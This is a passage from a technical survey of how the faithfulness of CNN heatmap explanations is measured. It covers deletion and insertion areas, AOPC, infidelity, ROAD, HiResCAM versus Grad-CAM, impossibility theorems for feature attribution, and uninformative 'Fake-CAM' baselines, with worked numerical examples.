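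AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k running from 0 to L

The result is averaged over all images. A high value means the class score fell early and by a large amount. Samek and colleagues divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and filled them with random values, so that a region would count as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the score. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they had little interest in the order of the irrelevant regions.

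One comparison covered three kinds of attribution method on three sets of 5,040 images, with a random ordering of the squares as a baseline. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels, had the highest AOPC on all three sets. On one set, heatmaps made from the gradients at the input pixels did worse than the random ordering.

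Deletion and insertion come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. For deletion, the tester:

1. records the class probability for the full image;
2. sets the hottest remaining pixels to zero, a fixed number at a time, and runs the network again;
3. repeats this until every pixel is zero;
4. plots the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and measures the area under the curve.

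A small area is good, because it means that the probability collapsed early. Insertion starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels from hottest to coolest. Here a large area is good, because it means that a few pixels were enough for the network to recognise the class. If s₀ to sₙ are the probabilities after each of n equal steps, the usual way to calculate either area is:

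area = (1/n) Σₖ (sₖ₋₁ + sₖ)/2, with k running from 1 to n

The table shows both tests for the two rankings of A, B and C, with the same replacement values throughout.

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.95, 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.05, 0.60, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.67 |
| B, A, C | 0.95, 0.62, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.05, 0.40, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.60 |

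The order B, A, C scores best on deletion, and A, B, C scores best on insertion. The other four possible rankings score worse than the best one on each test, so no heatmap could come first on both. AOPC is also higher for B, A, C (0.52) than for A, B, C (0.46), as on deletion. If AOPC is computed until nothing is left, it is essentially the deletion area with its sign reversed.

The two tests disagree because the regions interact. Deletion begins with everything visible, so its first step favours the region whose removal harms the prediction most. That is B, because removing it breaks up the pair. Insertion begins with nothing visible, so its first step favours the region that is most useful by itself, which is A. Shanklin and colleagues describe this as a difference in whether the tester reads the heatmap as showing that the prediction depends on the highlighted regions or that those regions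 are enough to support it. If every region contributed a fixed amount regardless of the others, the same ranking would come first on both tests.

Deletion and insertion can also score a heatmap differently because of its shape. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours heatmaps that pick out a few important regions sharply, while insertion favours more diffuse ones, which restore useful secondary detail along with the main evidence. The paper recommends deletion because it starts from the real image, whereas insertion starts from an artificial one that may be unlike anything the network has seen. This is a good argument for the early steps, but a full deletion test ends with an equally artificial image, and the area gives the last steps as much weight as the first. The argument therefore works better for tests that stop early, as Samek and colleagues' did.

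Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred background for the insertion test and plain zeros for the deletion test. If real pixels are restored onto a plain background, the outline of the restored region can look like an object, and an oval patch might be mistaken for a balloon. A blurred background avoids these sharp edges, and it gave every method a higher insertion score. They did not blur the deleted pixels because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred areas from their surroundings, so the probability would hardly drop.

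The two tests were used to evaluate RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class probability high. The table shows the mean areas on ImageNet photographs for RISE and Grad-CAM.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.109 | 0.677 | 0.615 |
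| RISE | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.727 | 0.666 |

RISE did better than Grad-CAM in every column. Insertion areas were better on ResNet-50, but deletion areas were better (lower) on VGG-16. This only partly supports Petsiuk and colleagues' statement that the values are better for ResNet-50, which they attribute to its being the better classifier. A likely explanation for this mixed result is that a less confident network has lower probabilities throughout, which reduces both areas whatever the quality of the heatmap. A difference in deletion area between two networks may therefore reflect their confidence more than their heatmaps.

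### Testing the heat values

Deletion, insertion and AOPC use only the order of the heat values. A heatmap with the values 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 gets the same results as one with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Two other metrics test whether the values themselves correspond to changes in the class score.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat the heatmap as a prediction. Let I be a change to the image, with Iᵢ the amount subtracted from pixel i. If h(i) is the effect of each unit of change at pixel i, the class score should fall by the sum of Iᵢ · h(i). Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction over many random changes:

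infidelity = E[(Σᵢ Iᵢ · h(i) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

E is the average over the changes, and lower is better. The tester decides which changes to include. Yeh and colleagues list several options, such as replacing the whole image with a fixed baseline, replacing only some of the pixels, or adding noise to the baseline. For photographs, they suggest removing square patches. They argue that removing pixels scattered at random loses very little information, because the neighbours of each missing pixel show roughly what was there.

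Faithfulness correlation, in the form given by Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, replaces the squared error with a correlation. The tester picks a number n, removes many different sets of n pixels, and compares the total heat of each set with the fall in the class score:

faithfulness = corr(Σ h(i) over the pixels in S, f(x) − f(x∖S)), over sets S of size n

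Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1. *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (2023) describes a closely related score called sensitivity-n. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 50,176 pixels, which form far too many possible sets of pixels to test them all, so Bhatt and colleagues draw sets at random and acknowledge that the estimate may be inaccurate.

Both scores depend on how much the tester removes at once. Suppose one heatmap gives A, B and C the values 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. Both sets of values add up to 0.90, which is exactly how much the class score falls when the tester removes all three regions.

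| Heat on A, B, C | Infidelity, one region removed | Infidelity, two removed | Correlation, one removed | Correlation, two removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.0545 | 0.0025 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.0238 | 0.0292 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

When one region is removed at a time, the heatmap that ranks B first does better on both scores, because removing A does little damage while B and C remain. The heatmap that ranks A first does better when two regions are removed. Removing A and C lowers the class score by 0.55, but removing B and C lowers it by only 0.35, since A still supports the class. Neither heatmap can be accurate for every combination, because each assigns a fixed value to every region, and a region's true effect depends on which others remain.

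Unlike correlation, infidelity depends on the scale of the heatmap. Doubling every value in the first heatmap would leave its correlations unchanged but raise its infidelity with two regions removed from 0.0025 to about 0.40. Software usually rescales CAMs to run from 0 to 1, so their values no longer have the units of the class score, and adding them up over thousands of pixels predicts changes that are far too large. Testers must therefore convert such maps to a suitable scale before computing infidelity, and their choice of conversion will affect the result.

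### Filling the gaps less conspicuously

When a tester removes the pixels that a heatmap marks as most important, the shape of the gap can leak information about the image. For example, replacing the hottest pixels in a photograph of a bird with flat grey may leave a silhouette that is still obviously a bird. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) proposes Remove and Debias (ROAD), a method designed to reduce this problem by making the gaps harder to see.

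ROAD estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours. The four that share a side with it get a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal ones get 1/12 each, so the weights add up to 1:

missing pixel = (1/6) · (sum of the 4 side neighbours) + (1/12) · (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

If the side neighbours all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When some of the neighbours are missing too, their equations are linked, and software solves them together. The method then adds a little random noise (standard deviation 0.1) to the filled pixels so that a network cannot recognise them by their exact relation to their neighbours. Rong and colleagues note that more sophisticated generative models could fill the gaps, but their method needs no training and has few settings to choose.

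The tester removes a growing share of the pixels in two orders. The most-relevant-first order starts with the hottest pixels, and the network's accuracy should fall quickly. The least-relevant-first order starts with the coolest pixels, and accuracy should stay high for as long as possible. With the same filling method, this second order produces the same altered images as an insertion test, in reverse. Rong and colleagues measured accuracy over a whole dataset, so their version of ROAD rates an attribution method rather than an individual heatmap.

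ROAD also avoids retraining. An earlier test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), trains a new network on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. This changes what the test measures, since the new network may rely on evidence that the original ignored. Retraining is also slow. Rong and colleagues took 65 minutes to evaluate one attribution method with ROAR and 33 seconds with ROAD.

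Domeniconi and colleagues turn ROAD into a single number for each image. They remove 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels in both orders, and average the difference in class probability:

ROAD = (1/|K|) Σₖ [f(coolest share k removed) − f(hottest share k removed)], with k in K = {0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8}

A higher score means better fidelity. In the three-region example, with one and then two regions removed, the formula gives 0.275 for the ranking A, B, C and 0.29 for B, A, C. The scores are nearly equal because the formula combines a deletion test, which favours B, A, C, with an insertion test, which favours A, B, C. Plotting the two tests as separate curves would show this kind of disagreement, which a single score can hide.

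*Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) reports the area under the curve separately for each order of removal, for nine attribution methods on satellite images of burnt land, as a check on ordinary deletion and insertion tests. The same method scored best in both orders, with an area of 0.114 when the most relevant features were removed first (lower is better) and 0.657 when the least relevant were removed first (higher is better). The paper describes ROAD as reducing some, but not all, of the artefacts of removal. This seems right, because filling a large hole from its edges produces a smooth patch of colour that still doesn't look like a photograph. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAD remains sensitive to the shape of the removed area.

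### What the tester has to choose

None of these formulas fully determines a result, so two papers can both report "deletion" or "faithfulness" scores that come from different tests. The table gives the settings from the original versions of five of the formulas.

| Score | Replacement value | Amount altered per step | Output recorded | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | Pixels darkened according to heat | Whole image at once | Probability | Predicted |
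| AOPC | Random values | One 9 by 9 square | Class score | Predicted |
| Deletion | Zeros | A fixed number of pixels | Probability | Predicted |
| Insertion | Blurred image | A fixed number of pixels | Probability | Predicted |
| ROAD | Estimate from neighbours, plus noise | A share of all pixels | Accuracy | True |

No replacement value is neutral for every image. Black pixels barely alter a night sky but stand out against snow. Bhatt and colleagues mention three options from earlier work: a baseline for which the network's output is close to zero, the average of the training images, and a fill from a generative model. The choice can change which attribution method ranks first.

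**Step size.** Testing a 224 × 224 image takes 50,176 runs of the network if the tester removes one pixel at a time, but 224 runs if the tester removes 224 pixels at a time. Larger steps save time but hide differences between rankings. If the tester removed two of the three regions in the first step, both rankings would start by removing A and B and would get the same deletion score. Very small steps have another drawback for CAMs, because the order of the pixels within a grid cell comes from the software that enlarged the heatmap, not from the network.

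Shanklin and colleagues' general definition of a faithfulness test allows the output to be either the class probability or the raw score, which is the class score before the softmax turns it into a probability. The two can give different results. Suppose a network has two classes, with raw scores of 8 and 0, so the probability of the first class is 0.9997. If removing a region halves the first raw score to 4, the probability is still 0.98, and a test based on probabilities will show almost no effect. The probability can also fall when the evidence for the first class has not changed. If the first score stays at 4 while the second rises from 0 to 4, the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.5. One argument for using the raw score with Grad-CAM is that Selvaraju and colleagues compute the method's gradients before the softmax, so a deletion test that records probabilities checks the heatmap against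 a different quantity from the one it was made to explain.

Fidelity can be computed for the predicted class or the true class, which are the same when the network is right. If the network labels a husky as a wolf, a test on "wolf" examines the decision it made, while a test on "husky" examines evidence that was too weak to produce that label. The true class may also start with a very low score. Average drop would then treat a fall from 0.03 to 0.01 as equal to a fall from 0.9 to 0.3, since both are drops of 67%. The tester has to use the same class throughout the test, even if altering the image changes the network's prediction.

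### Other meanings of fidelity

Some papers use "fidelity" for something that has nothing to do with heatmap accuracy. Tagaris and Stafylopatis (2020), in *Hide-and-Seek*, train a network to hide as much of each image as it can while still classifying it correctly. The part it leaves visible serves as the explanation. They define the fidelity of such a network as the share of the original network's performance that it keeps:

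fidelity = performance of the interpretable network / performance of the original network

Fidelity is the accuracy of the interpretable version divided by the accuracy of the original network. If the original is 60% accurate and the interpretable version is 50% accurate, the fidelity is 50/60, or 83%. Interpretability is defined as the share of the input that the network hides, so a network that hides 80% of the pixels has an interpretability of 0.8 whether or not a person can make sense of the rest.

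"Fidelity" can also refer to a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates a complicated one to explain it. *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* uses the word this way, to mean the agreement between the surrogate and the original. Agreement is a stricter requirement than equal performance. Two networks that are each 60% accurate have a fidelity of 100% by Tagaris and Stafylopatis's formula, but they could give the same answer on as few as 20% of the images if they make their mistakes on different ones.

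## What definitions and proofs show about the scores

The definitions alone show that overlap with an object cannot measure fidelity for every network. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) gives the example of a network that recognises trains by their tracks and boats by the water around them. The false heatmap gets the higher overlap score, as it does for the hospital network that detects a cross. A heatmap that faithfully highlights the tracks has an IoU close to 0 with the outline of the train, while one that wrongly highlights the train can reach 1.

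The correct reference region would outline the places that the network used. Draelos and Carin point out that nobody can draw this region by hand, since anyone who understood the network that well would not need a heatmap. The usual substitute is the region that a good network should use. Li and colleagues explicitly state the expectation that a network should classify a dog by its face and not by the background, but a particular network may not do so.

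Draelos and Carin conclude that IoU should never be used to judge whether a heatmap is correct, and that only a proof can show that a method is faithful to a type of network. Their argument rules out IoU as a test of fidelity when nobody knows what the network uses. Their demand for a proof is too strong, because altering an image and recording the class score also provides evidence, though imperfect.

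A heatmap can highlight areas outside the object even when the network has not learned a shortcut. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) discuss suppressor variables, which do not predict the label by themselves but help a model remove noise from features that do. They suggest that lighting may be one in images. Suppose a network judges fruit by its brightness. The fruit's own brightness is 3 and the lighting adds 5 everywhere, so the fruit measures 8 and the background measures 5. The network subtracts the background from the fruit and correctly gets 3. If a tester paints the background black, the result becomes 8, so a faithful heatmap should highlight the background. But the background does not predict the label by itself, so an auditor who took the highlighting as evidence of a shortcut would be wrong. Haufe and colleagues conclude that fidelity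 to the model is not enough for diagnosing faults, and that researchers must define a correct explanation separately for each purpose.

### When overlap is informative

A low overlap score has two possible causes. Either the network uses something other than the object, or the heatmap does not accurately show what the network uses. The best reply to the shortcut argument is that overlap becomes informative once other evidence rules out one of these causes.

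Suppose a tester finds, for many images, that the class score barely changes when everything except the object is covered but drops sharply when the object is covered. Low overlap between heatmap and object on these images is then evidence against the attribution method. The covering tests must use the same images as the overlap score, since a network may use the object in most photographs and a shortcut in the rest. If the overlap score is IoU, the tests must also show how much of the object the network needs, since IoU penalises even a faithful heatmap when the network needs only part of the object.

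Draelos and Carin argue, conversely, that low overlap counts against the network if a proof guarantees that the heatmap is faithful. They studied two networks whose faithful heatmaps had an average IoU of about 29%, and concluded that the networks seemed to make some use of the background and of other objects. This inference is weak because IoU would also be low if the networks used only small parts of the target objects. Relevance mass accuracy would separate the two cases better, since it does not penalise partial coverage.

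Li and colleagues raise a similar problem for average drop and average increase. The class score may change because of the network or because of the heatmap, yet researchers use the change to rate the heatmap alone.

### What Grad-CAM loses by averaging

A guarantee of fidelity is possible for some networks because their last step is simple enough to write out. Suppose the last convolutional layer feeds directly into a single fully connected layer, which gives every cell of every feature map its own weight. With b as a constant, the class score is:

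S = b + Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

The gradient of S with respect to a cell is the cell's weight, so HiResCAM's cell-by-cell products of gradients and values add up to:

H(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

These are the terms that the network itself adds up, so the cells of H sum to S − b. Grad-CAM replaces every weight with w̄ₖ, the average weight of its feature map. Before either method sets negative cells to zero, the Grad-CAM map L differs from H by:

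L(i, j) − H(i, j) = Σₖ (w̄ₖ − wₖ(i, j)) · Aₖ(i, j)

An example with one feature map, four cells and b = 0 shows how large the difference can be.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the feature map | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Weight | 6 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | 12 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM (average weight 1) | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The class score is 6. Grad-CAM's hottest cell is cell 2, which the network multiplies by zero, and its next hottest is cell 3, which lowers the score. A network with the weights 0, 0, 4, 0 would get the same Grad-CAM map because its average weight would also be 1, but its whole score would come from cell 3.

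The difference disappears when all the weights of a feature map are equal, which global average pooling ensures. The guarantee therefore depends on what follows the last convolutional layer, and it covers only maps made at that layer.

| After the last convolutional layer | Examples | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling, then one fully connected layer | ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet | Guaranteed, same as the original CAM | Guaranteed, same as the original CAM |
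| One fully connected layer without pooling | Modified ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Several fully connected layers | VGG-16 | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Comparing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM at the last layer of an ordinary ResNet is therefore pointless, because the maps are identical. The same algebra probably explains the supposed software bug in Costa and colleagues' vote on heatmaps of a chihuahua, where Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM had the same distances on every image. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) defines XGrad-CAM's weight for a feature map as the average of gradient times value, divided by the average value. If the gradient is the same number g in every cell, both XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM give the map a weight of g. Costa and colleagues used a ResNet-50, so the two methods' heatmaps should match if both came from its last convolutional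 layer.

To get maps that differed, Draelos and Carin removed the pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 and trained them on photographs from the PASCAL collection. They compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines, choosing the best threshold for each method, class and network. Grad-CAM had a higher mean IoU than HiResCAM on both the ResNet (31.8% against 29.1%) and the DenseNet (29.4% against 28.9%). The method without the guarantee therefore scored higher on overlap, although the DenseNet margin is tiny and HiResCAM scored higher for 9 of the 20 classes on that network. Draelos and Carin also showed 250 pairs of ResNet maps to online workers, with five answers to each question. For 18 of the 20 classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be more focused on the object. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM's averaging tends to spread heat beyond the places the network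 used, and so happens to cover more of the object.

The guarantee applies to cells of the final feature maps, not to the pixels under them. Each convolution combines neighbouring positions, so by the last layer a cell's value may depend on a much larger part of the image than the square it covers in the heatmap. Deleting a cell inside the network therefore lowers the score by exactly H(i, j), but blackening the square beneath it may change the score by a different amount. This difference may also help to explain the finding in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) that most CAM methods can highlight parts of an image that cannot affect the network's output.

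### One requirement, several tests

In a single weighted sum, it is clear what it means for the network to use a cell. For a whole network it is less clear, and fidelity tests differ partly because they adopt different meanings. Shanklin and colleagues describe each test by three choices. The tester decides which altered inputs x′ to compare with the original x, what response from the network counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results of all the comparisons:

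fidelity = aggregate of ℓ(f(x), f(x′)) over the chosen inputs x′

Here ℓ is the rule that assesses each response. It may use the network's scores only for the original and the altered input, and the tester may not consult the network's scores to choose the alterations. The scheme leaves out retraining tests such as ROAR. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in this form and sort them into three groups.

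| Group | Criterion | Altered inputs | What counts in favour | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Random changes | Heat values predict the change in score | Mean |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Total heat rises with the fall in score | Correlation |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | A large fall | Single comparison |
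| Dependence | AOPC | Top-ranked regions replaced in steps | A large fall | Mean |
| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features | Noise added to top-ranked features | A large change | Mean |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | A small fall | Single comparison |
| Retained support and invariance | Insertion | Top-ranked pixels restored in steps | A high score | Mean |
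| Retained support and invariance | Prediction gap on unimportant features | Noise added to the other features | A small change | Mean |

Average drop is not among the eight, but it would fit in the last group because it keeps what the heatmap highlights and counts a smaller fall in the model's confidence as better.

Shanklin and colleagues call two tests rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one network score and input, the tests rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. The three-region network is already an example for deletion and insertion. Their proof uses a score that depends on four features and equals 20 when all are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are computed on the two features with the highest values.

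| Values given to the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one test. The one that perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature comes last on the other two tests, because the first two features alone give a score of only 1. Adding a feature never lowers the score, so the disagreement does not depend on odd behavior by the network. One constructed example is enough to prove that the tests are not equivalent, but it does not show how often they disagree on real photographs.

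Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreement arises because the criteria define different quantities, not because of measurement error. Every number in the table is exact, so more careful measurement could not change the winners. Error may still explain some smaller disagreements, such as those that arise from sampling too few alterations. The researchers leave open whether disagreements caused by the choice of replacement value also count as error. Averaging the tests into a composite score makes sense if they are noisy measurements of one quantity, but it obscures the result if they measure different quantities.

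They explain this by saying that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation has to be accurate, but a list of highlighted features can be read as either of the two claims that separate deletion from insertion. They also consider whether researchers hold rival concepts of accuracy, for example that an explanation must match the network's internal computation. They set this aside because all eight criteria judge accuracy by the network's scores, but that is partly a result of which criteria they included. Draelos and Carin's proof uses the internal computation as its standard, so for heatmaps the disagreement about concepts seems real.

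If the requirement is incomplete, the tester has to justify the choice of test by how the explanation will be used. Shanklin and colleagues discuss the notices in which American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. In one of their examples, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A procedure proposed by Wells Fargo researchers would split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons would name the late payments and the inquiries. Yet the applicant could lower the score more, by 4, by correcting either half of the combination. Splitting the effect avoids counting it twice, but naming the combination would do more to help applicants improve their position. Shanklin and colleagues' scheme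 identifies this choice, but they do not say which aim should take priority.

Similarly, a hospital needs a dependence test on the printed markers in X-rays to find out whether removing them would change a network's diagnoses. To find out whether the lungs alone would support a diagnosis, it needs a retained-support test.

Jacovi and Goldberg wrote in 2020 that researchers lacked a consistent definition of faithfulness. They found that existing tests rest on three assumptions: that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, and that parts of the input contribute independently. Heatmaps and removal tests rely on the third assumption, which is false whenever features interact. Jacovi and Goldberg also warned against treating people's success at a task as evidence of faithfulness.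 They imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when a language model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to spot the model's errors, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with its reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg proposed measuring how faithful a method is, for particular models and tasks or for particular kinds of input, and asking whether it is faithful enough to be useful. This is compatible with Shanklin and colleagues' position, but a graded score still requires a decision about what to grade. Jacovi and Goldberg also thought it unproductive to keep proving methods unfaithful by counterexample, because any explanation simplifies the model and so will always be inaccurate for some input. This caution applies to the four-cell example above, which shows that Grad-CAM can be wrong but not how wrong it usually is.

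### What the impossibility theorems cover

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) accept that two models with the same explanation always exist. Their stronger result is that, for certain methods, there are always two such models that differ in exactly what the user wants to know.

The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the values φⱼ that it gives to the input features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, such as a black image:

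Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature to many combinations of other features, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

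The problem appears even in a network that responds to a single pixel. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.8 and the baseline is black (0). Completeness requires the pixel's heatmap value to equal f(0.8) − f(0). In network P, the class score rises from 0 to 0.6 as the brightness goes from 0.2 to 0.4, then stays flat. In network Q, the score stays at 0 until the brightness reaches 0.7, then climbs steeply, passing 0.6 at a brightness of 0.8. The pixel's heatmap value is 0.6 in both networks, but a slight change in brightness would greatly change Q's score without affecting P's.

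Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any pair of behaviours near the input. Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from a feature's value which of two behaviours a model has. If sensitivity and specificity are the rule's success rates on the two behaviours, then:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Guessing by coin toss also reaches 1. The theorem requires a baseline that extends outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also requires a family of models rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size do. Each success rate is the lowest over all the models in the family that show the behaviour, so the result describes the worst case, and a rule may still work on the networks that people train. Two exceptions are that complete and linear methods describe linear models correctly, and that the plain gradient always reveals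 the effect of a sufficiently small change.

Experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attribution methods to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. On the three image datasets, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and two other methods performed close to random guessing. But both questions were about single pixels, and coarse heatmaps aren't designed to answer such questions. The experiments also included no CAMs.

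The theorems do not cover ordinary CAMs. Fanale (2026), in *GRALIS*, notes that Grad-CAM is not complete, and that setting negative cells to zero makes Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and HiResCAM nonlinear. Fanale defines linearity a little differently from Bilodeau and colleagues, but the theorems do not apply to any method that is not complete. In the four-cell example, the class score is 6, but the Grad-CAM map adds up to 11 and the HiResCAM map adds up to 12 after its negative cell is set to zero. CAMs also assign values to cells inside the network, whereas the theorems concern a model's inputs.

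Two borderline cases remain. If HiResCAM keeps its negative values and only one fully connected layer follows, its map is complete with respect to the cells. Cai shows that the map's values are then Shapley values, on which SHAP is based. But the class score is a linear function of the cells in this case, so the values describe that function correctly. The method in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* approximates SHAP values for whole feature maps and uses them as weights. When several nonlinear layers follow, as in VGG-16, the theorems might apply to conclusions about individual feature maps, but not to the finished heatmap.

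A CAM can be unreliable even when the theorems do not apply to it. Two networks with weights 6, 0, −2, 0 and 0, 0, 4, 0 produced the same Grad-CAM map, although their weights for cell 3 have opposite signs, so no rule based only on that map could tell the networks apart.

A later paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear (strongly correlated). Its computer-checked core proof assumes only the Rashomon property, roughly that equally good models can rely on different features. The result may matter for images because neighbouring pixels are usually correlated, but the paper's detailed calculations concern decision-tree models and a form of linear regression.

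Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. For example, they calculate that if a watermark covers ten pixels and the model's output cannot change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence on the watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Fidelity tests use such runs to grade a heatmap, but a tester who already suspects that the model relies on the cross on an X-ray can check this directly, without a heatmap.

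## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

Researchers can create cases like the printed cross instead of looking for them. They draw heatmaps that contain no information, replace a network's weights with random numbers, add the only useful evidence to an image, or prevent part of the image from affecting the output. They therefore know before running the test how a sound score or heatmap should behave.

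### Heatmaps with no information

The simplest way to test a score is to apply it to a worthless heatmap. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) built one called Fake-CAM in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*. Its value is 0 at the top left pixel and 1 at every other pixel, whatever the image, class or network. Masking an image with it blackens only that one pixel, so the class score hardly changes. Poppi and colleagues compared Fake-CAM with real methods on six networks, using all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. The table gives the results for two of the networks.

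| Heatmap | Average drop, VGG-16 | Average drop, ResNet-50 | Average increase, VGG-16 | Average increase, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 66.4% | 33.0% | 5.9% | 24.3% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.9% | 12.8% | 20.1% | 40.6% |
| Score-CAM | 26.1% | 8.6% | 24.8% | 46.0% |
| Fake-CAM | 0.15% | 0.38% | 45.5% | 47.5% |

Fake-CAM had the lowest average drop on all six networks, never above 0.4%. Score-CAM, the best of the real methods, ranged from 5.4% to 26.1%. Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM also beat every real method on average increase, but in their results it did so on only four of the six networks. On ResNet-101, for example, Score-CAM reached 47.9% and Fake-CAM 44.0%. Even so, an uninformative heatmap should not score nearly this well. It can because blackening one pixel slightly raises or lowers the class score, and average increase counts even the smallest rise.

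Fake-CAM did less well on deletion and insertion. On ResNet-50, its deletion area was 0.38, against 0.13 to 0.17 for the real methods, and its insertion area was the lowest. On VGG-16, however, its insertion area was 0.36, well above Grad-CAM's 0.20, even though nearly all of Fake-CAM's pixels have the same value and the software therefore restored them in an order unrelated to the network.

Overlap scores can also be higher for an uninformative heatmap than for a real one. Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023) found in *Opti-CAM* that Fake-CAM scored 99.8% in the pointing game on ResNet-50, compared with 69.8% for Grad-CAM. The software probably counted a hit if any of the thousands of equally hot pixels lay on the object. Fake-CAM also had a higher F1 score (57.7% against 49.8%), because it covers every object completely, but lower box accuracy (47.9% against 56.2%).

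### Composite scores

Poppi and colleagues responded with a composite score, ADCC, which combines average drop with two properties of the heatmap. Coherency measures whether a method gives the same heatmap again when it is run on the masked image. Complexity is the average heat, so it is low for a compact heatmap. If M is the heatmap, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and M′ is the heatmap for the image masked by M, then:

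coherency = (1 + corr(M, M′)) / 2

complexity = average of M over all pixels

ADCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − drop))

ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, 1 − complexity and 1 − average drop, so it is close to zero if any of the three is. For Fake-CAM on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 1 − complexity is 1/50,176, which makes its ADCC about 0.00006 despite perfect coherency and almost no drop. Among the real methods, Score-CAM had the highest ADCC on four networks and Grad-CAM on the other two.

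Only one of the three parts, average drop, involves the class score. A heatmap that never changes has perfect coherency, and complexity can be calculated without running the network. A small round blob in the middle of every image would score very well on both, so only average drop could show that it is a poor explanation.

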